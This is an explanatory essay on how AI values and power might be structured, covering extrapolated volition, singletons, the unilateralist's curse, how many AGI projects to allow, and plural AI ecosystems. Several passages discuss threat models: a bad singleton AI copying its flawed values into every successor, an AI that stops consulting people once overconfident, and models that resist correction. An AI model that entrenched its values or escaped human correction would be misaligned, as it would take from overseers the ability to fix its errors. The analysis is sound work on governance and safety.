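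### Giving the AI humanity's extrapolated wishes

One way to avoid choosing an AI's values directly is to have it work out what people would want. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed this for the first superintelligent AI. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. If the diamond is in box B, then in an important sense Fred wants box B. Similarly, Yudkowsky suggests that the AI should act on what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they want to be and had matured together.

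Yudkowsky preferred this to a short list of moral principles because the programmers could get the list wrong or leave something out. For instance, an AI that protected people from every harm might take away their freedom. He wanted the design to search for mistakes that people would later regret and correct them in advance.

The AI would act where people's extrapolated wishes agreed. A strong, settled preference among 10% of people could outweigh a weak, confused one among 60%. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. In the models' terms, this is a strict approval rule that gives objections extra weight, so it resembles a hierarchy more than a polyarchy. While writing, Yudkowsky came to think that such rules might make a flawed first version too hard to replace, and he no longer wanted to build them in from the start if they had that effect.

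An AI that simulates a vote, instead of holding one, predicts everyone's wishes with a single method. If that method is faulty, it can distort every prediction in the same direction. In this respect the AI is still a single decider, and agreement among billions of simulated people may be no safer than a single opinion.

Yudkowsky considered adding a Last Judge, a person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no before the AI started. Unlike a copy of the AI, the judge could make different mistakes, so this would be an independent second approval. Yudkowsky worried that the judge would reject good futures as well as bad ones. He noted that Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by much of life in 2000, including interracial marriage. The check would also happen only once. After a final decision to let the AI run, neither the judge nor the programmers would have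 any further say.

The extrapolated wishes might be bad. Yudkowsky acknowledged that a selfish majority could vote to exclude everyone else. He refused to prevent this with a list of rights, because he expected to get some of the rights wrong. He preferred to let programmers abandon the project before the final decision, without letting them steer it towards a result they wanted.

He also argued against starting with an AI that served each person's wishes separately. He reasoned that a collective AI could later divide its authority among individuals, but an individual design would lock in the programmers' rules for how people interact. That is a good argument if the collective AI works as intended, but if its values are wrong, it may have no reason to give up its authority.

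LessWrong's later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, which Yudkowsky helped edit, presents the proposal as something to do only if developers are extremely confident that they can give an AI complicated aims. Developers would therefore still have to get the AI's values right, by defining the extrapolation correctly and giving the AI the aim of carrying it out.

### Could the AI notice a mistake in its values?

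The models treat error rates as known, and in practice an organisation learns them by comparing its decisions with results. This works for a value error only if someone with different values scores the results. Let x be a project's true value, b the amount by which the AI's values overrate projects of that kind, and e its misjudgment of this particular one. Before the project, the AI expects a value of

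x + b + e.

Afterwards, the AI scores the result as x + b. The difference between its forecast and this score is e, so it can learn to judge better. But b cancels out, so the AI can't discover it however much experience it has. Someone who scored the results at x would find a difference of b + e. If e averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1, the average difference over 100 projects would usually be within about 0.1 of b.

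In a world of many states, outsiders do some of this scoring. Bostrom lists several things that can limit the damage when one state goes wrong: more successful rivals may overtake it, other states may intervene, some of its people may leave, new technology may arrive from abroad, and thriving neighbours may inspire reform. None of this would happen in a bad singleton, so he warns that "all the eggs are in one basket". He suggests that a good singleton could deliberately preserve different societies within itself, but a bad one, which would need this most, might not.

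A bad singleton could also last. Bostrom thinks surveillance and other security technologies might let a singleton prevent internal challenges indefinitely. A human ruler eventually dies, and the next one may be better. In Sah and Stiglitz's model of succession, q₂ is the chance that a bad manager chooses a good successor. If an AI with bad values can copy them into every later version of itself, q₂ is zero, so the run of bad managers never ends.

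The models also average over many projects, so gains on some can offset losses on others. This is reasonable for most everyday decisions, but not for one that could cause an irreversible disaster. Suppose an AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly accepting each project that would cause such a disaster. After 100 of these projects, the chance of disaster is 9.5%. If each project also needed approval from an equally accurate and independent second decider, the chance would be 0.01%. One very accurate decider may therefore be enough for reversible decisions but not for irreversible ones.

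An error rate of 1 in 1,000 would also be hard to confirm. Testers would need about 3,000 realistic cases without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate was that low. They would have to know the right answer in each case, and the AI would have to behave the same way in the test as in power.

### What if the AI is unsure of its values?

An AI that allows for the possibility that its values are wrong has a reason to ask for a second opinion. Suppose it is 90% sure that a project is good by the right values. If so, the project gains 1, and if not, it loses 20. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.9 − 2, or −1.1, so the AI should not simply accept the project. Refusing is worth 0. Now suppose it can ask people who would approve 90% of good projects and 10% of bad ones, at a cost of 0.1. Asking and following their answer is worth

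0.9 × 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 20 − 0.1 = 0.51.

The AI does best by asking. Like the lower bureau of a hierarchy, it then sends up projects that look good and leaves the final decision to someone else. An AI that was certain of its values would see no benefit in asking and would accept the project immediately.

Yudkowsky's design has a similar feature. When people's wishes are too confused or unpredictable to extrapolate, the young AI leaves the question open and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or shuts down. Where humanity's future depends on choices people haven't made yet, it would keep the options open.

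This caution helps only if the AI is uncertain about the right things. An AI that is unsure how much the river matters may ask about it, but an AI that has never considered that the river might matter will not ask. The AI must also treat people's answers as evidence about the right values. If it thinks people are confused, it has less reason to follow their answers.

A cautious AI may also stop asking as it becomes more confident. In the example, asking is worth more than going ahead only while the AI is less than about 99% sure that the project is good. If it passed that level by mistake, it would stop asking just when a second opinion was most needed. This could be prevented by requiring people's approval no matter how confident the AI is, but an AI that people could overrule would no longer be sovereign.

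## What do the models say about many principals deciding separately?

Having many principals spreads the risk of bad values but leaves the average loss unchanged, provided each controls only its own part of the resources. If any one of them can make a decision that binds everyone, disaster is more likely with many principals than with one.

Suppose that each of ten principals has an independent 10% chance of having disastrous values, and that a principal with such values will ruin whatever it controls. The table compares four ways of dividing control.

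| Arrangement | Average share lost | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|
| One principal decides everything | 10% | 10% |
| Separate shares | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Any one of the ten can ruin everything | 65% | 65% |
| Ruin requires six of the ten to agree | 0.015% | 0.015% |

When ten principals each control a separate tenth, one of them ruins its share on average, so the group loses 10% of the total on average. A single decider also loses 10% on average, but it loses either everything or nothing.

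If any one principal can ruin everything, the arrangement is a true polyarchy, because a single approval commits everyone. If ten principals each independently have a 90% chance of having acceptable values, the probability that all ten do, and that everything survives, is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If each principal instead controls a separate tenth, there is still a 65% chance that at least one has disastrous values, but each such principal destroys only its own tenth.

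A majority rule makes ruin very unlikely, and requiring all ten principals to agree would make it even less likely. But a unanimity rule would also give each principal a veto. If principals with disastrous values oppose a project that would help everyone, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten would block it.

Which arrangement applies depends on how far the harm from one principal's decision can spread, not on the number of principals. A farmer who plants the wrong crop loses one harvest, while a laboratory that releases a dangerous virus can harm the whole world. The same states may therefore have separate shares in farming but form a true polyarchy in virus research. A new weapon can turn separate shares into a true polyarchy without any change in the law.

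*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) considers the extreme case, in which many people can each end civilisation. In its example, 3,000 molecular biologists each have a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year. The total risk is about 0.3% a year, which gives civilisation an even chance of lasting 231 years. One more actor with the same odds, even a superintelligent one, would hardly change this. But the paper also considers a highly malevolent superintelligence that adds as much risk as 50,000 such people, which by the same arithmetic would cut the 231 years to about 13. A newcomer therefore matters little only if it is no more dangerous than the people who already have this power.

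### The unilateralist's curse

A true polyarchy can do harm even if all its members have good values. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Publishing the discovery might help people develop defences, but it might also help someone build a weapon. Most of the scientists think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and it soon becomes common knowledge.

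When several people can each start a project that affects everyone, the most optimistic of them decides whether it happens. If they all act on their own judgment, they will start too many bad projects, even though each wants only the common good. Bostrom and colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*.

In their model, a project has a true value V, and each of N people sees V plus an independent error. Let F(d) be the chance that an error is below d. A person wrongly approves a project with a negative V if the error is greater than −V, which has a probability of p = 1 − F(−V). As in any polyarchy, the chance that at least one person approves it is

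1 − (1 − p)ᴺ = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ.

If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the project's value is −1, one person deciding alone would start it 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person starts it rises to about half with four people and 58% with five.

As a group of competent, independent people grows, its majority vote becomes more accurate, but its highest judgment becomes less accurate because a larger group is more likely to include someone who is far too optimistic.

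Irreversible projects are the most dangerous. In 1859 the grazier Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia, thinking that a few could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Many others could have imported rabbits, but their restraint made no difference once Austin had. Even when people can undo a project, they may waste resources reversing it or fight over whether to restart it.

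The curse also works in reverse when any one person can stop a project. Any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto most of its resolutions, so the most pessimistic of the five decides. In the same bell-curve example, five people who each have a veto would block a project worth +1 in 58% of cases. The model leaves out national interests, which motivate some of the Council's vetoes.

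### How to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in such situations become less willing to act alone. They describe three ways to follow it.

The simplest remedy is to share information and discuss the project before anyone acts. But people may not know who else could act, and they may still disagree after talking. Sharing the information can also be dangerous, as it would be with the airborne HIV.

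People can also raise their acceptance thresholds without talking to one another, as firms in a polyarchy do. Suppose project values follow a bell curve with an average of zero, and the values and the errors in judging them both have a standard deviation of 1. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that two people should each act only on projects that appear worth at least 0.54, and four people only on those that appear worth at least 1. These people choose the threshold that is best for everyone, whereas the firms care only about their own profits.

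The remaining option is for people to keep their own opinions but act only if an agreed procedure allows it. Bostrom and colleagues give a deliberately silly example in which only the tallest person able to start the project may decide. This works because height has nothing to do with optimism. Majority votes and following existing laws and customs are more practical procedures.

The table uses the same bell curves to show how often five people would start a bad project worth −1 and a good one worth +1.

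| Rule | Bad project starts | Good project starts |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on their own judgment | 58% | almost 100% |
| All use the best common threshold | 8% | 95% |
| One person, chosen arbitrarily, decides | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |

The majority vote does best of the last three rules on both kinds of project, but it requires people to find one another and keep their word. If they can't communicate, each person could adopt a policy of acting only when they believe a majority would agree. Separate national laws are not enough, because the most permissive country decides for the rest of the world.

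Agreements of this kind sometimes hold. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they had discussed the risks. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines that most of them accepted.

Deciding who should have a vote is harder. If only those able to start a project can vote, the group will leave out people who thought it was a bad idea and so never developed the means to do it. The voters will then be too optimistic on average. A project may also affect millions of people who have no power to start it. Bostrom and colleagues raise both problems but don't settle them.

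### Is the curse as bad as it looks?

The calculation that the curse gets steadily worse as groups grow assumes that people act on their first impressions. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Feddersen and Pesendorfer's analysis of strategic jurors to researchers deciding whether to write a risky paper. If all the others stay silent because they have doubts, a researcher who favours the paper should have doubts too. But if everyone reasoned this way, silence would no longer be evidence of doubt, and each researcher would have a reason to write the paper after all. In the stable outcome, researchers who favour the paper write it only some of the time.

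Suppose 15 researchers each have a 75% chance of judging the paper correctly, and good and harmful papers are equally likely and equally important. If they reason carefully, those who favour the paper write it about 15% of the time. A harmful paper then appears in about 43% of cases, compared with 99% if everyone acted on first impressions, but a good paper goes unwritten in about 18% of cases. A majority vote would make either mistake less than 2% of the time. Careful reasoning therefore means that a harmful paper is no longer certain to appear in a very large group, but it works much less well than deciding together.

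Real people seem to adjust only partly. In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers and judges. Participants often acted when a project looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. Reluctance to be solely responsible for a bad outcome made them more cautious, but usually not enough, so they acted alone too often. This reluctance reduced the problem when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

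Another objection is that people who defied the majority have often been right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, gives the examples of Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Ignaz Semmelweis, and argues that a general rule of conformity would slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues had already raised this objection, using the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War even though most people with access to them presumably opposed it.

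Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse moved them closer to the right amount of it. That would justify tolerating the curse only where conformity is still strong.

The examples also fit the model badly, because the curse concerns people who want the same result and disagree about how to get it. Slaveholders did not share Tubman's aims, so their opposition was not evidence that she had misjudged the common good. Where values conflict, as they often will among states, the reason for following the majority has to be fairness or keeping the peace.

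Readers of the post suggested a compromise, "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which would preserve the independent opinions that a majority vote needs.

Institutions may also handle the problem without anyone thinking about it. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but points out that society often benefits when people can try things most others consider worthless. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on for testing, because later stages are meant to catch dangerous drugs. In the models' terms, the drug faces a hierarchy after the researcher approves it, so one optimistic approval does not commit anyone else. A doomed business venture loses money mostly for its own investors, which makes it closer to separate shares.

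Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where such protection is missing, as with rare but extreme disasters, weak regulation and new technology. He thinks all three apply to future AI.

### Do more AI projects mean more danger?

The same question arises about how many organisations should try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. One argument for having few is that each attempt may produce an AI with disastrous values, so more attempts mean more chances of disaster. Each project would add to the danger even if all of them agreed that the risk was worth taking, so this differs from the unilateralist's curse, which comes from disagreement.

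Whether the risks add up depends on whether the less successful projects can also cause a disaster. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models both cases, with sᵢ as the odds that project i avoids disaster and sᵢ/(1 + sᵢ) as the corresponding probability. If every project can cause a disaster independently, the probability that none does is the product of these probabilities. If only the winner of the race can cause one, the probability of safety is their average, weighted by each project's chance of winning.

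Suppose five projects each have a 5% chance of causing disaster. If all five can cause one, the total risk is 23%. If only the winner of the race can, the risk is 5%, the same as with a single project. But racing might lead projects to spend less on safety, and the least careful might be the most likely to win. If the projects have risks of 2%, 2%, 2%, 2% and 17%, their average is still 5%, but the total rises to 11% if the riskiest one has a 60% chance of winning and the others have 10% each.

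More projects may also bring more chances of success. If each of five projects has an independent 40% chance of finding a reliable way to give an AI good values, there is a 92% chance that at least one succeeds, compared with 40% for a single project with the same ability. That helps if the successful project can share its method with the others or protect people from their AIs. Otherwise, a safe AI in one laboratory does not prevent a disaster in another. A single project might also have more money and staff than any of the five, and so a better chance of finding the method.

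Replacing five organisations with one reduces the number of risky attempts only if that one makes fewer attempts than the five would have. If it trains five AIs in succession, each with an independent 5% chance of causing disaster, the total risk is about 23%, the same as if five organisations had each trained one. Having fewer projects is safer mainly if the remaining one has time to check each AI before it builds the next.

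Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares one project with several. It argues that a single project would probably reduce racing among Western developers, though regulation could also do this, and developers sometimes compete to look safer than their rivals. The effect on a race with China is unclear, because pooling computing power might give the United States a longer lead and more time for safety work, but it might also lead China to pool its own efforts.

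The effect on theft is uncertain too. Having several projects gives thieves more targets. If each of three projects had a one-in-three chance of having its AI stolen, there would be a 70% chance of at least one theft. A single project could spend more on security, but it would attract more determined attacks.

Forethought worries most about concentration of power. Rival projects have the expertise to expose one another's misconduct and a commercial reason to sell the public access to their best systems. A single project could have rules that served the same purposes, but its leaders could abandon them more easily. The researchers' best guess is that a single project would probably be worse overall, though they are very uncertain and call their work a rough note. They compare only Western projects, so even if the West had a single project, several states might still be able to cause a disaster.

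### How many people should hold power?

The ten-principal example suggests that when principals have separate shares, their number doesn't affect the average result. In a model from Forethought's *The value of moral diversity*, the number does matter, because people with rare good values can use resources that most others don't want.

The model assumes that there is a correct moral system and that the value of the future rises in proportion to the resources used in line with it. After rapid progress in AI, a group of powerholders divides up the resources of space. A few are "bodhisattvas", who are determined to use as much as possible for what is truly good. A few are "rivals", who want the same resources for incompatible purposes. The rest are "easygoers", who want a good life in our own galaxy and care little about distant ones.

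An easygoer with total control would leave the distant galaxies unused. If there are many powerholders, the bodhisattvas and rivals can buy these galaxies cheaply. With B bodhisattvas and R rivals, the share of the possible value that people achieve is

B / (B + R).

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 people is a bodhisattva and 1 in 10,000 is a rival. A single powerholder chosen at random achieves 0.01% of the possible value on average. A thousand powerholders achieve about 9%, ten thousand achieve 43%, and a hundred thousand achieve almost 50%. Beyond that, adding more makes little difference, because the group almost certainly already includes both types in roughly equal numbers.

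More powerholders also mean a greater chance of a "destroyer", someone willing and able to ruin everything, perhaps by starting a wasteful race through space. In the model, the future has zero value if there is even one destroyer. So although bodhisattvas benefit from separate shares, destroyers make the arrangement a true polyarchy, because any one of them can decide the outcome for everyone.

Forethought puts the best number of powerholders at about 10,000 when the model includes destroyers. Its overall range of about 10,000 to 1,000,000 also reflects other benefits of diversity. One is that people can jointly fund projects that each values only a little. If each person values a shared project a hundredth as much as their favourite private use of the same money, at least 100 people must contribute before the deal benefits them. Some projects may need a million contributors.

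Another benefit is that powerholders can challenge one another's values. Most of this gain comes from increasing the number of powerholders from one to between ten and a hundred, because a dictator may hear only from people who depend on the dictator's favour. Larger groups may include advocates of rare moral ideas that others would accept once they understood them.

The range depends heavily on rates that nobody has measured. The model estimates how common bodhisattvas are by multiplying guesses about how many people have a strong enough commitment to doing good, reflect in the right way and start from the right intuitions. The result runs from 1 in 4 to 1 in a million. The rate of destroyers, which Forethought calls a wild guess, is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million. The table gives the best number of powerholders for some possible rates, assuming that rivals are as common as bodhisattvas.

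| Rate of bodhisattvas | Rate of destroyers | Best number of powerholders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | about 500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 5,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | about 26,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | about 50,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | about 550,000 |

The best number of principals depends more on how rare good values are than on how rare destroyers are. Making destroyers 10,000 times rarer multiplies that number by about nine, while making bodhisattvas (principals with good values) 10,000 times rarer multiplies it by more than a thousand.

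Forethought thinks it rather unlikely that one person could destroy everything, because the others would probably foresee the danger and prevent it. It also assumes that powerholders differ as much as people chosen at random. A small group that seized power together would probably be much more alike, so ten colleagues from one laboratory might offer little more diversity than one person. After accounting for unfairness and the kind of people who seize power, Forethought thinks the best number of powerholders is probably above its range.

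The model is most persuasive about very small groups. Under most of the rates it covers, moving from one powerholder to thousands brings large gains, while moving from thousands to millions may help or harm. But it measures success by a single correct morality, so it has little relevance for someone who thinks people's different aims can all be legitimate.

### The case for plurality

People who favour many AIs over one often argue that if one of them has bad values, its developers and rivals can learn from the failure and build the next one differently.

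This requires the others to be able to contain the AI that goes wrong. In the ten-principal example, suppose that the others stop each disastrous principal with probability c, independently each time. The chance of ruin is then

1 − (1 − 0.1(1 − c))¹⁰.

If c is 50%, the chance is 40%. It falls below the single decider's 10% only if c is above about 90%. Whether that is realistic depends largely on whether attack or defence is easier. Police can contain most criminals because one criminal can do only limited harm, but a few failures to contain an engineered virus could be disastrous.

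History gives some support to plurality, since concentrated power led to several of the worst catastrophes of the last century, such as the famine that followed Mao's collectivisation. But while the record is strong evidence about the dangers of dictators, it is much weaker evidence about what happens when many people have access to weapons that could destroy everyone, because for most of history no small group could have done that.

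Competition can also change how much each principal controls over time. Suppose two begin with equal resources, and one grows by 5% a year while the other grows by 4% because it spends more on helping people. After 100 years, the first has 72% of their combined resources. Control may therefore shift towards whoever cares least about things other than growth, unless laws or agreements limit this.

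Others argue for diversity because they think nobody can make a single AI reliably safe. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) describes a *PNAS Nexus* paper in which Hector Zenil and colleagues argue mathematically that people can't fully predict the behavior of any AI powerful enough to count as generally intelligent. They conclude that nobody can guarantee such an AI's aims will match human ones. They propose "agentic neurodivergence", an ecosystem of AIs with different goals and values that keep one another from extremes.

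Zenil and colleagues gave AI models different roles, such as putting human welfare or the environment first, then tried to push them towards extreme positions on ethical questions. Commercial models, including GPT-4 and Claude, were hard to push into harmful positions, but the same resistance made them harder to correct if they were already wrong. Open-source models were easier to influence and expressed a wider range of views, which the researchers regard as a strength of the group as a whole.

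The experiment shows that models can influence one another in discussion. It offers little evidence about whether they could restrain one another when they control weapons or money, and if others can easily correct a model, they can also easily corrupt it. The impossibility of guaranteeing how a powerful AI will behave doesn't favour many AIs over one either. If people can't fully predict any powerful AI, they can't fully predict the members of an ecosystem of them, and in a true polyarchy one dangerous member can cause harm without the others' agreement.

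### If the principals rely on similar AIs

The benefits of having many principals depend on their making different mistakes. If ten governments all let a few similar AI models make their decisions, they may act on only one or two sets of values. The correlation between the models' values is unknown, but the table shows how a latent correlation of 0.6, like the one between different language models' judgments, would affect the ten principals.

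| How the principals' values are related | Separate shares: average loss | Separate shares: chance of losing everything | Any one can ruin everything | Ruin needs six of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 1 in 10 billion | 65% | 0.015% |
| Latent correlation of 0.6 | 10% | 0.4% | 36% | 4.7% |
| Identical | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Similarity makes a true polyarchy safer, because ten principals with similar values give fewer separate chances of disaster. It makes majority rule and separate shares more dangerous. A majority rule that would fail in about 1 in 7,000 cases with independent principals fails in about 1 in 21 with a correlation of 0.6. With separate shares, similarity doesn't change the average loss, but it raises the chance of losing everything from almost nothing to 1 in 250.

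Similar AIs would also make it harder for principals to contain one another. A state that relied on its own AI to detect another principal's dangerous plan might miss it if both AIs had the same blind spot, or approve of it if they had the same values.

Some of the benefit could survive if people kept control of their AIs. Two governments might use the same model to predict the effects of a dam but weigh the electricity and the flooded villages differently. They would share the model's prediction errors but keep their own values. How independent they remained would depend on whether they could tell when the AI's advice contained a judgment about what mattered, and whether they were willing to reject it.
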